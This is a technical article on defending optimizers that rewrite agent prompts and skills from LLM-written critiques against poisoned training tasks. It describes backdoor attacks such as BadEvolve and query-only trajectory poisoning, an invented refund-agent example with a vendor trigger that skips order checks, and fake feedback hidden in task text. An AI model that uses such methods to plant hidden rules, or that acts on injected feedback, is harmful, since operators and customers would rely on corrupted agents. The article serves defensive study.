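# Contamination-robust design for optimizers that learn from LLM-generated critiques

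## How optimizers learn from written critiques

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a database lookup or a spreadsheet library. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the *agent text*: a prompt with standing instructions, often a set of skills (files describing how to do a particular kind of work), and any lessons stored from earlier runs. Developers usually cannot change the weights of a commercial model, but they can rewrite the agent text, and researchers have built optimizers that do this for them.

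Such an optimizer runs the agent on example tasks, has a language model write down what went wrong in an attempt and what to change (the *critique*), and edits the agent text accordingly. Many papers call a critique that guides an update a *textual gradient*, because it has the same role as a numeric gradient in training a neural network.

The method assumes that the tasks were written in good faith. If an outsider wrote some of them, the optimizer may be learning partly from material chosen to steer it. Statisticians have long studied how to estimate from partly corrupted numbers, but free-text updates differ from numbers in ways that begin inside the optimization loop.

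### One round of the loop

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers refund requests. The optimizer takes a batch of m tasks. Task i has an instruction with its data, xᵢ (a customer's message and the order records), and a reference answer yᵢ (the correct decision). The agent uses its current text pₜ to produce an attempt τᵢ, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and output. A scorer compares the output with yᵢ and returns a score rᵢ, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

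Language models perform most of the remaining steps. A *critic* reads the task, the attempt and the score, then writes a critique cᵢ. An *aggregator* combines the critiques of the batch. An *editor* reads the combined critique and the current text, then writes a candidate, p′. Many optimizers then run an *acceptance test*, usually on held-out tasks not used to write the edit, and discard the candidate if it does no better than the current text.

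An ordinary gradient step on weights θ, with loss L and step size η, is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/m) Σᵢ ∇L(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The critique-driven step is

cᵢ = Critic(pₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

p′ = Edit(pₜ, Agg(c₁, …, cₘ))

pₜ₊₁ = p′ if Accept(p′, pₜ), otherwise pₜ

| Ordinary step | Critique-driven step | Role |
|---|---|---|
| θₜ, the weights | pₜ, the agent text | What the update changes |
| L, the loss | rᵢ, read together with the attempt τᵢ | How badly task i went |
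| ∇L, a vector | cᵢ, a critique | What task i suggests changing |
| (1/m) Σᵢ, an average | Agg, which joins or merges texts | Turns m suggestions into one |
| −η, the step size | Edit, sometimes with a cap on the number of edits | Applies the change |
| No counterpart | Accept | Can veto the change |

The correspondence is loose. Textual "gradients" are not mathematical gradients, as Zhou, Uehara and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToolGrad*, and a later section discusses how far critiques behave like them. For contaminated data, the averaging row is the important one. The numeric step gives each task's vector a weight of 1/m, so one task in a batch of ten supplies a tenth of the sum's terms, and its influence is bounded if its vector's length is bounded. Textual critiques have no such weight. An aggregator that simply joins them passes each one to the editor in full, and nothing in the formula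 prevents the editor from acting on a single sentence in a single critique.

Batches stay small because a model's context, the amount of text it can read in one call, is limited, and accuracy can fall before that limit is reached. In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried giving the critic all the training examples at once on algebra problems. At most 110 examples fitted into the context, and accuracy began to fall beyond 50. Batches of ten drawn from 350 examples beat the best all-at-once run by more than one percentage point. But results with small batches were unstable. With batches of five, stopping at round 56 instead of round 24 changed validation accuracy by more than 20 points, even though no adversary had tampered with the data.

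### How TextGrad passes critiques backwards

The vocabulary is older than the systems now in use. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method for improving prompts that classify text, for instance as hate speech or not. ProTeGi collected the prompt's errors on a batch of 64 examples. A model described the prompt's flaws from four errors at a time, and another call edited the prompt to fix them. A search procedure kept the four best versions at each step. ProTeGi already had the critique and edit steps, but it now matters mainly as history because it optimises only a single prompt.

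Real agents chain several model calls, and a bad final answer may come from an instruction three calls earlier. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, which *Nature* published in a later version in 2025, dealt with this by borrowing backpropagation, the procedure that carries an error signal from a neural network's output back to its inner weights. TextGrad treats the system as a graph. Every prompt, intermediate text and output is a variable v, and an arrow runs from v to each variable w that some call computes from it. The critique of v is then

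critique(v) = ⋃ ∇(v, w, critique(w)), taken over all successors w of v

Here ∇ is a call to a model, which takes the variable, the output computed from it and the criticism of that output, and explains how to improve the variable. TextGrad makes another call where calculus would multiply derivatives, with at most one call for each arrow in the graph. The symbol ⋃ means a union, so a variable used by five later steps collects five separate pieces of feedback.

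Suppose the refund agent uses two model calls. A lookup call turns the customer's message into a case summary, and a decision call turns the summary into a reply. The reply approves a refund for an order that does not exist. The optimizer works backwards from this reply. One model call produces the criticism that the reply should not have approved a refund before someone confirmed the order. A second call takes the summary, the reply and that criticism, and produces the criticism that the summary contains no order number. A third takes the lookup prompt, the summary and the criticism of the summary, and suggests that the prompt should tell the model to ask for the number. The editor then rewrites the lookup prompt. Because each call interprets the text before it, a claim introduced at the reply can end up in an instruction used for every future case.

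TextGrad concatenates the critiques from the separate tasks in a batch. In the prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used batches of three for twelve rounds, 36 examples in all, and kept a new prompt only if it improved on the last round's validation score. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and the weaker GPT-3.5 did the tasks. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting test and from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics. The exact figures are uncertain. When Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) ran the released code with somewhat different model versions for *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, they got 89.2% on counting, but only 72.0% on a word-sorting test where the original figure was 79.8%.

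### What different optimizers edit

TextGrad mostly edits prompts or single answers, while Trace, built by Cheng and colleagues, edits prompts, program code and numeric settings together. In one experiment, Trace tuned a prompt template, a function that adapts the prompt to each question and a function that extracts the final answer. Average accuracy over 23 reasoning tasks rose from 41.6% to 59.5%, compared with 55.3% for an optimizer that changed only the prompt. Trace passes back the feedback on the final output along with the execution trace, a record of which values the program computed from which, instead of a chain of critiques. One model call uses both to propose new values, which made Trace about three times faster than TextGrad. However, this design produces no separate critique that someone could inspect or discard before the edit.

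The skill-writing optimizers of 2026 edit files. *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), tested mainly on spreadsheet work, edits a package with three layers: a short description that determines when the skill applies, a main document that the agent loads whenever the skill is active, and extra files that it opens only when needed. The editor therefore chooses both the content of a lesson and where to put it. The agent loads a bad line in the main document on every spreadsheet task, but it may never open an extra file containing the same line. SkillGrad's critic comments on failures and also on successes at tasks that the agent had failed with the original skill. The optimizer keeps a memory of recurring patterns from batch to batch.

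In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 40 training tasks in ten batches of four. To save cost, they ran no acceptance test and kept the last version whether or not it was the best. In one run, accuracy on the test tasks rose to 72.5% after ten rounds and then fell to 70.0% after thirteen, so even clean tasks can produce harmful edits. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It caps the number of additions, deletions and replacements in each round and keeps the result only if it raises the score on a separate set of selection tasks. The finished skills resulted from one to four accepted edits.

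*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates the skill once instead of in rounds. The agent attempts all the training tasks with the starting skill, and a separate model call proposes a patch from each attempt it can explain. Further calls merge the patches in groups, then merge the results until one patch remains, which the system applies to the skill. The system instructs the merging calls to prefer patterns that many patches share and to drop one-off edits. *Trace2Skill* justifies this on the grounds that edits recurring across independent patches are evidence of something systematic about the tasks. This reasoning is sound when the tasks are independent, but an adversary who writes five of them can make the same edit recur across patches.

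### Where the tasks come from

Research papers mostly use public datasets, which are often built from material written by strangers. SkillGrad, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill all use versions of SpreadsheetBench, whose makers drew it from questions people posted on Excel forums. SkillGrad and Trace2Skill use a version that humans validated, so the examples were checked before the optimizer used them. A company that scrapes its own examples may have no such check.

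Commercial services learn from customer traffic. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) announced the general availability of a service that uses records of live sessions to suggest changes to prompts and tool descriptions. The service also provides batch tests and comparisons on live traffic to check the changes before rollout. Its documentation, AWS's *Recommendations*, uses a customer support assistant as the worked example. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) describes a similar loop, which can use synthetic tasks or past sessions. One of its opening examples is a support agent that looks up an order's status without first asking for the order number.

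Other systems pool traffic from many users. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from separate users during the day, updates one shared set of skills at night and sends the updated skills to everyone. The nightly test compares the old and new versions of a skill on tasks that also come from that day's interactions. A user who can influence an update may therefore also influence its test, although the published experiment simulated only eight users, none of them hostile.

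The source of a task determines how much of it an outsider controls. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who adds a limited number of tasks and chooses both the instruction and the reference answer. It argues that this is realistic because tasks can come from user submissions or public sources. The argument fits open submissions and loosely checked datasets best. A customer talking to a support agent, by contrast, controls only one side of the conversation. The operator picks the evaluator that scores it, so the customer can influence the optimizer only through how the agent and the critic interpret the exchange.

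Training only on failures can raise the share of training tasks that come from an adversary. SkillGrad draws its training tasks only from those that the starting skill fails, and AWS offers an optional filter that keeps only low-scoring sessions. Both choices make sense for learning because failures carry most of the information, but a competent agent also fails tasks whose reference answers are wrong, so such tasks easily pass the filter. With one of its starting skills, SkillGrad failed 76 of 200 candidate tasks. If an adversary had written four of the 200 (2%) and the agent had failed all four, they would have made up 5.3% of the pool the optimizer learned from.

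### A refund agent with three lessons

Everything in this refund agent scenario is invented except the common lesson, which follows Microsoft's example. The shop starts with a prompt that only tells the agent to be helpful about refunds. It has 40 clean tasks, each with a customer's message, the order records and the correct decision. The optimizer goes through them once, in four batches of ten.

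In 24 of the 40 tasks, the customer gives a wrong order number or none at all, and the agent approves the refund anyway. The true lesson is to check the order number first. In two other tasks, the person asking for a refund received the item as a gift, and the agent wrongly refuses because it finds no buyer account in that person's name. An equally true but rarer lesson is that gift orders have no buyer account, so a missing account is no reason to refuse. The agent already handles the other 14 tasks.

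An adversary now adds k poisoned tasks to the 40 clean ones. They all involve one named vendor, and their reference answers approve refunds without checks. The adversary wants the agent to learn to skip the checks for that vendor and handle every other request normally. The vendor's name is the *trigger*, the feature that sets off the planted behaviour. The *contamination fraction* ε is the adversary's share of all the tasks, k/(40 + k). It is 4.8% with two poisoned tasks and 20% with ten, which also add a fifth batch.

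An average batch of clean tasks contains six order-number cases. The two gift orders land in the same batch with probability 9/39, or 23%, so in most runs the aggregator never receives more than one gift critique at a time. Once an edit has taught the agent to check order numbers, those tasks pass, and an optimizer that criticises only failures no longer produces critiques of them. A later batch with one gift order and one poisoned task would then yield two critiques, one true and one planted, so the adversary would control a tenth of the batch but half of the critiques the editor reads. SkillGrad also comments on newly solved tasks, which would reduce this effect because the order-number cases would still supply critiques.

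With k = 2, the gift lesson and the vendor lesson also look alike. Each is supported by two tasks and appears to be an exception to a general rule. But the shop's records confirm that gift orders lack a buyer account, while they contain nothing that exempts the vendor from checks.

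## Poisoned tasks as contaminated data

Two of the refund shop's 42 tasks are vendor tasks, so its sample is contaminated, meaning that most of the data come from the source it wants to learn from and a few come from elsewhere. The standard model of contamination is in Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), a reprint of a 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a set of measurements when some are bad. The model fits tasks fairly well but fits the critiques written about them less well.

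### Huber's model and two stronger adversaries

Let P be the distribution of clean tasks and Q any other distribution. In Huber's model, every task is an independent draw from

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

so it is clean with probability 1 − ε and comes from Q with probability ε. The adversary chooses Q and may know both P and the algorithm, but has to choose before anyone draws the sample. Nothing restricts Q, which could produce the same vendor task every time. A robust method therefore has to limit the damage for every possible Q, given only that ε is small.

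The number of poisoned tasks varies from sample to sample. If the shop drew 42 tasks with ε = 1/21, it would get two poisoned tasks on average, but none in 13% of samples and four or more in 14%.

Two stronger models let the adversary look at the data first. An *adaptive additive* adversary reads the clean sample and then adds a fixed number of tasks. Under *strong contamination*, the adversary reads the sample and replaces a share ε of the tasks, choosing which ones to replace. This is the main model in Kamath's (2024) survey, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that an adversary who can replace data points can always imitate one who only adds them.

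Replacement matters most for rare lessons. If an adversary adds two tasks to the refund data, all 40 clean tasks remain, including both gift orders. If the adversary instead replaces two tasks, they can remove both gift orders, leaving two tasks that support the planted vendor lesson and none that support the true gift lesson.

Injected tasks fit the additive models, because people who submit tasks normally cannot delete anyone else's. If the task set is public, the adversary can read it before adding to it. Security researchers commonly call this case "data poisoning", according to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021). A customer who cannot see the task set has to add tasks without knowing what it contains. Huber's original model is still slightly too weak for this case, because it draws each bad task independently, while one person writing five tasks can plan them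 together. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe a model that does fit, in which the adversary adds a fixed number of arbitrary points without seeing the rest. Replacement models fit an intruder who can edit the stored tasks. A narrower, label-only model fits a dishonest annotator who can change reference answers but not instructions.

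Blanc and Valiant also proved that reading the data first gives an adversary little extra power when data are plentiful. Suppose a method works on n points against a blind adversary. If an adaptive adversary corrupts a larger pool of m points and the method runs on n points picked from it at random, the method does almost as well as before, because the adversary cannot tell which points will be used. But the proof requires m to grow roughly as n⁴. An optimizer that uses ten tasks would need about 10,000, before counting other factors, and skill optimizers often train on about 40. Some growth is unavoidable, because in one of the problems that *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) analyses, n points are enough against a blind adversary, while an adaptive one raises the requirement to about n^(4/3). With 40 tasks, keeping the pool private may therefore help, but these results do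 not show by how much, so it is safer to design for an adversary that has read the pool.

### Noise and honest mistakes

Kamath lists both a curator's errors and deliberate poisoning as causes of contamination, and Huber's model covers both. The practical difference is that an adversary coordinates the poisoned tasks so that their critiques point in the same direction. If the shop's staff mislabel two of 42 tasks by accident, one might wrongly allow a late return and the other wrongly refuse a damaged item, and the two critiques would then point in different directions.

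More data also help less when an adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of them. If the clean data follow a bell curve, the median's error has one part that shrinks as 1/√n and another proportional to ε, which more data do not reduce. Kamath notes that no estimator can improve on this total error by more than a constant factor.

Critic error is a different problem from poisoning. A critic may misread a good task, and because the same model writes every critique, it may misread many tasks in the same way. If the refund critic tends to blame the agent's tone whenever a customer is angry, that mistake could appear in 30 of 40 critiques even with no poisoned tasks in the pool. Huber's model assumes that the share 1 − ε of the data is sound, so methods that rely on a sound majority offer no protection here. The remedy is a better critic, and a developer can look for the bias by having people review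 critiques of trusted tasks.

The fraction ε also has to refer to tasks, not critiques, because criticising only failures can make the adversary's share of the critiques larger than its share of the tasks. The critiques also depend on the agent text, which changes between rounds. Once a planted rule is in the prompt, the agent may handle clean tasks differently, which would change the next round's critiques of those tasks. A guarantee that treats critiques as independent draws from P_ε could therefore hold for at most one round.

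### How one task reaches several parts of the loop

Bad information can enter the loop in four places:

| Entry point | Who normally produces it | What uses it next |
|---|---|---|
| Task text, xᵢ | Anyone whose tasks reach the pool | The agent and the critic |
| Reference answer, yᵢ | The task's author or an annotator | The scorer and often the critic |
| Score, rᵢ | The operator's scorer or an outside service | The critic and often the acceptance test |
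| Critique, cᵢ | The critic model | The aggregator and the editor |

An adversary does not need access to all four. In one vendor task from the refund example, the adversary writes the customer's message and sets the reference answer to "approve". The agent, which has learned to check order numbers, finds none and refuses. The scorer compares the refusal with the reference answer and returns 0. To explain the 0, the critic writes that the agent should have skipped the check for this vendor. The score and the critique are now wrong too, although the adversary wrote neither. The scorer and the critic both worked correctly, so testing them on clean tasks would reveal no fault.

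In some systems, the adversary does not even need to control the reference answer. The adversary in Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, has only an ordinary user's access, submitting tasks and seeing the replies. The task text leads the agent to carry out the planted behaviour in its own attempt, and the optimizer then learns from that attempt. Luo and colleagues tested the attack on SkillOpt and Trace2Skill with four models. Averaged over three benchmarks, the attack success rate ranged from 46% to 71% depending on the model and optimizer. The attack was less reliable in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where the success rate averaged 37.6% and ranged from 0% to 97.3%.

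Systems that pool finished sessions give outsiders still more control. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the adversary contributes complete records, including the attempt and its outcome. A participant in a shared skill service might be able to do this if the service accepts session logs from users' own machines, though a customer of the refund agent normally could not.

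### Harmful tasks, false scores and fake feedback

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues compared several entry points in the same set-up in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025; presented at EACL, March 2026). They used TextGrad to rewrite the system prompt of a chat assistant, with GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the optimizer. The tasks came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with 100 for optimization and 300 for testing. Each run took 50 steps with batches of ten. A separate model scored the replies for helpfulness, and the optimizer had instructions to make the assistant more helpful. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests that the assistant answered harmfully, started at 0.07 or 0.08.

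| Training tasks | Score shown to the optimizer | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Honest helpfulness score | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests | Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | +0.48 |
| Harmful requests with fake feedback in the text | Honest helpfulness score | +0.23 |
| 10% harmful requests with fake feedback, 90% mostly benign requests | Honest helpfulness score | +0.10 |
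| Harmful requests | Honest score from a different helpfulness model | +0.16 |
| Harmful requests | Honest correctness score | +0.18 |

Harmful requests alone did not make the assistant less safe. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to prioritise safety and refuse such requests, without being instructed to. False scores did make the assistant less safe. The optimizer was still instructed to increase helpfulness, but the score it received measured harm, and it rewrote the prompt to raise that score. Trace, which uses a different update method, gave a similar increase of 0.45.

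In the fake-feedback runs, the adversary had no access to the scorer, but the task contained text resembling a score, which the optimizer treated as real feedback. An adversary who could write only xᵢ therefore gained some of the power of one who could write rᵢ. Clearly marking where each task's text begins and ends cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07. A later section examines this defence.

Most of these runs are not contamination in Huber's sense. In five of the six, every training task was a harmful request, so the adversary controlled all the tasks (ε = 1). Only the 10% run has a small contaminated share, averaging one poisoned task per batch. Its increase of 0.10 is also hard to attribute. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the −0.02 from harmful requests alone, but the two runs differ in both the fake feedback and the 90% of other requests. They do not report a run with the same mixture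 and no fake feedback, which would separate the two effects.

The measure itself complicates the comparison further. The change in ASR is

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

so every figure compares the worst of the 50 prompts with the starting prompt. Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because a developer might stop at any step. This is reasonable for a worst case, but a maximum also picks up chance fluctuations. Suppose the true rate stayed at 0.08 throughout, and each measurement varied as it would with a fresh random sample of 300 requests. The highest of 50 measurements would then be about 0.035 above the true rate. The real measurements were not independent, so this is only a rough guide. It is still enough to make the gap between 0.10 and 0.07 uninformative, while the gap between 0.48 and −0.02 is far too large to explain this way.

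For harmful requests alone, using the maximum ASR strengthens the finding, because even the worst of the 50 prompts did better than the starting prompt. For the other runs, the maximum is the peak ASR, not the ASR of the prompt a developer would have ended up with. In the main fake-feedback run, ASR rose in only 44% of steps, compared with 49% when the requests contained no fake feedback, so the increase of 0.23 did not come from a steady climb.

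In the last two rows of the table, Zhao and colleagues did not tamper with the feedback. They changed to a scorer that measured helpfulness or correctness and gave less weight to safety. This change raised ASR by 0.16 or 0.18, not far below the effect of the fake feedback. Combining fake feedback with the correctness scorer raised ASR by 0.48, as much as replacing the scores outright. Someone investigating an unsafe optimized prompt should therefore check the scorer before concluding that an outsider poisoned the data.

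### BadEvolve and its four stages

BadEvolve, an attack by Lin and colleagues (November 2026), is closer to the refund example. The adversary adds up to B poisoned tasks to plant a behaviour tied to a trigger. The adversary knows how the optimizer works and can read the clean training tasks, but does not see the victim's skills or know which model the victim runs. BadEvolve tests candidate tasks on a substitute agent and revises them based on the results.

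For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues set B = 20 and attacked Trace2Skill, SkillGrad, SkillOpt and A-Evolve, an optimizer that maintains several skills for the agent to load when needed. The agent ran on the Kimi-K2.5 model. Two of the three benchmarks had 40 clean training tasks, so ε was 1/3. The third, OfficeQA, had 50, so ε was 2/7. Across the twelve combinations of optimizer and benchmark, the ASR averaged 79.6% and ranged from 59.3% to 100%. Accuracy on clean test tasks fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points compared with training on clean tasks alone.

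Both averages cover a range of results. The eight combinations with ε = 1/3 average 84.1% and the four on OfficeQA average 70.7%, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to ε. Clean accuracy barely changed in most combinations, but on spreadsheet tasks it fell by 5.9 points for SkillGrad and 4.3 for SkillOpt. The larger drop is about six of the 100 test tasks. A developer who happened to have a clean run for comparison might notice it, but would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

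The planted behaviour in these runs was an extra piece of output, and the reference answers were correct, so the poison was also correct on its own task. A later section covers this difficulty. Lin and colleagues separately tested false reference answers, which were meant to make the agent answer wrongly when the trigger appeared. On table questions with A-Evolve, the trigger made 80.0% of previously correct answers wrong with Kimi-K2.5 and 54.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Trace2Skill and Kimi-K2.5, it made 34.0% wrong. The 79.6% average therefore applies to adding output, which is an easier goal than corrupting answers.

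BadEvolve tracks four stages that an attack has to pass. *Induction* means that the editor writes the planted rule into a skill. *Activation* means that the agent loads that skill when the trigger is present. *Following* means that the agent does what the rule says, and *Effect* means that this produces the outcome the adversary wanted. The success rate is the product of the conditional rates:

ASR = p(Induction) × p(Activation | Induction) × p(Following | Activation) × p(Effect | Following)

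A weaker attack that Lin and colleagues built for comparison failed in three systems, at a different one of the first three stages in each. SkillGrad's editor left the rule out. A-Evolve's editor included it, but the agent loaded no skill on the test task. With Trace2Skill, the agent loaded the rule and ignored it. Combining critiques more carefully affects almost only the Induction stage. If the editor includes the rule, its effect depends on where the editor put it and how the agent uses its skills.

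Lin and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned tasks, using Trace2Skill on the two benchmarks with 40 clean tasks:

| Poisoned tasks, B | All tasks | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 45 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 20.0% |
| 20 | 60 | 33.3% |
| 30 | 70 | 42.9% |
| 40 | 80 | 50.0% |

ASR generally rose with the budget, while clean accuracy stayed close to its level without poisoning. Most of these budgets are large by the standards of robust statistics, which usually treats contamination as a minority of the data. At B = 40, the adversary supplies half the data.

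The main budget of 20 poisoned tasks would also be conspicuous in a small pool that someone reviews by hand. BadEvolve builds each poisoned task from a clean task that stays in the training set, so every poisoned task has a near-copy there. A simple search for near-duplicates might find them. Lin and colleagues tested no defences and left them to future work, so their results show what happens when an operator doesn't check the training tasks.

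### Does the fraction or the count matter?

The sweep kept the clean set at 40 tasks, so the share and number of poisoned tasks rose together and their effects cannot be separated. Collecting more clean tasks can protect a team if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned tasks, but it does not help much if success depends on their number.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from training model weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20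 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

A plausible explanation is that clean data do not contradict a rule with a rare trigger. Clean documents that never include the trigger phrase contain no evidence about how the model should respond to it. Similarly, in the refund example, the 40 clean tasks never mention the vendor, so no clean critique contradicts the vendor rule.

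For general damage, by contrast, the poisoned fraction matters because clean text competes directly with corrupted text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corrupted text without any trigger and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The loss in quality followed a power law, approximately Cεᵃ, where ε was the poisoned fraction and a depended on model size and training time. In a critique-driven optimizer, a planted exception could likewise depend mainly on the number of poisoned tasks, and a general decline in accuracy mainly on their fraction.

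Chen and colleagues tested the question more directly in SkillClaw, the system that pools sessions from many users. They varied both the number of poisoned records, k, and the total number of records, n, and counted how often the resulting skill contained the planted behaviour:

| Poisoned records, k | All records, n | ε | Skills with the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
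| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The clearest comparison is between one record in 30 and three in 100. The fractions are almost equal, but the success rate is 20% with one record and 88% with three. Holding k at three while cutting the fraction from 30% to 3% made little difference. The last row adds almost nothing, because five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time even if the true rate were still 20%.

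Chen and colleagues attribute the jump between one record and two to recurrence, since an optimizer can treat one odd record as an accident, but two that agree look like a pattern. Souly and colleagues suggest a different mechanism for model training, in which a model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. An editor that writes free text can add a complete rule in one edit instead of accumulating small changes, which may be why two or three records were enough here while training from scratch took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

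The experiment has limits. The adversary supplied complete records, not just tasks, and SkillClaw's optional quality checks were off. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the skill contained the behaviour, which corresponds to Induction in BadEvolve. The success rate also depended on the optimizer. With three poisoned records in 30, the planted behaviour reached the skill in 91.0% of 600 SkillClaw trials but 61.5% of 600 Trace2Skill trials.

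The fraction of poisoned tasks could matter more in optimizers that limit how many lessons they accept. Under SkillOpt's cap on edits, enough well-supported clean lessons might displace a planted one. In one BadEvolve trial, SkillOpt ranked the planted edit low because few attempts supported it. An aggregator that keeps only patterns found in, say, a tenth of the critiques would also depend on the fraction, though it would discard rare true lessons along with planted ones. Batching complicates this because two poisoned tasks in the same batch of ten make up a fifth of it, however large the full pool is. A direct test would keep the same three poisoned tasks while increasing the clean tasks from 40 to 400, using several optimizers.

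For the refund shop, increasing the clean tasks tenfold to 400 would cut the two poisoned tasks' share of the data from 4.8% to 0.5%. But unless some of the new tasks involved the vendor, the optimizer would still have no clean example showing that the vendor's refunds need the usual checks.

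## Breakdown points and robust averages of scores

An optimizer learns partly from numeric scores. A scorer grades each attempt, though some developers average the grades of a panel of LLM judges instead of using one scorer. An average's *breakdown point* measures how many bad numbers it can tolerate, and statisticians have several kinds of average that tolerate far more than the ordinary mean. These tools apply to scores with little change, but LLM judges tend to make errors together, which the standard theory does not cover.

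### How many bad scores break an average

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the sample that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983) developed the version for finite samples, according to *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016). For an estimator T and a sample X of n values, it is

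ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞ }

where the supremum covers every sample X′ that differs from X in at most m values.

Suppose five judges grade one of the refund agent's replies as 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the program that reads the grades accepts any number because of a bug. An adversary replaces the lowest grades with 1000, one at a time. The trimmed mean in this table drops the highest and the lowest grade and averages the other three.

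| Grades | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 1000 | 206 | 8 | 8 |
| 7, 8, 9, 1000, 1000 | 404.8 | 339 | 9 |
| 8, 9, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 603.4 | 669.7 | 1000 |

One bad grade in five is enough to break the mean, because every grade enters the sum in full. The mean's breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible. A trimmed mean that drops k values from each end withstands k bad grades but breaks at k + 1, so its breakdown point is (k + 1)/n, the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*. With five grades and k = 1, that is 2/5. The median breaks only when bad grades reach the middle position, which takes three of the five. When n is even and the median is the midpoint of the two central values, half the grades are enough to break it.

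Papers define the breakdown point differently. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the largest share of bad values that an estimate tolerates, so the median of three judges has a breakdown point of 1/3. Using the smallest share that breaks the estimate gives 2/3. Under either definition, the median survives one bad judge but not two. For injected tasks, it makes more sense to count the values that the adversary adds. The mean then breaks at 1/(n + 1) and the median at 1/2, so an adversary facing 40 clean values would have to add 40 more to break the median.

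An estimate that shifts along with its data has a breakdown point of at most about one half. If five of ten grades cluster around 7 and the other five form a cluster of the same shape around 1000, no one can tell from the grades alone which cluster the adversary wrote. The limit doesn't apply to an estimate that ignores the data. A scorer that always reports 7 has a breakdown point of 1, which is why *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) excludes constant estimators from the comparison. An optimizer that rejects every edit is robust in the same useless sense, so a breakdown point means little unless accuracy on clean data is also reported.

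An estimate can also move a long way without breaking down. Two bad grades shifted the median in the table from 7 to 9, which on a ten-point scale could make a mediocre reply look excellent. Below the breakdown point, the median is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest grades, and that range is wide if the honest judges disagree widely.

### When each judge gives several grades

Judges often grade several qualities at once, such as correctness and tone, so each judge supplies a vector. One option is to take the median of each coordinate separately. The *geometric median* instead treats each vector as a point and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all N of them:

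GM(x₁, …, x_N) = argmin_z Σᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖

With one coordinate this is the ordinary median, and with squared distances it would be the mean. The mean is less robust, which we can see by picturing each point as pulling z towards itself. Under squared distances the pull grows with distance, so one remote point can outweigh all the near ones. Without the square, every point pulls equally hard at any distance. If m bad points dragged z very far away, the N − m honest points would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, with a combined strength close to N − m. The bad points' combined pull is at most m, so they cannot hold z there unless they make up at least half of the total.

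Suppose five judges grade correctness and tone as (6, 7), (7, 7), (8, 7), (7, 6) and (7, 8). The geometric median is (7, 7). If the adversary changes the first judge's vector to (1000, 7), the mean jumps to (205.8, 7), but the geometric median moves only to about (7.6, 7). If the adversary also changes the second judge's vector to (1000, 7), the geometric median moves to (8, 7). Changing the third judge's vector as well moves it to (1000, 7).

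The geometric median of N judges' grades has a breakdown point of ⌈N/2⌉/N, where the brackets mean rounding up. With an even number of judges, corrupting half of them can therefore be enough to break it. If two of four judges give 7 and the other two give 1000, every number from 7 to 1000 has the same total distance to the four grades, so both 7 and 1000 are geometric medians.

### Protecting gradients from bad workers

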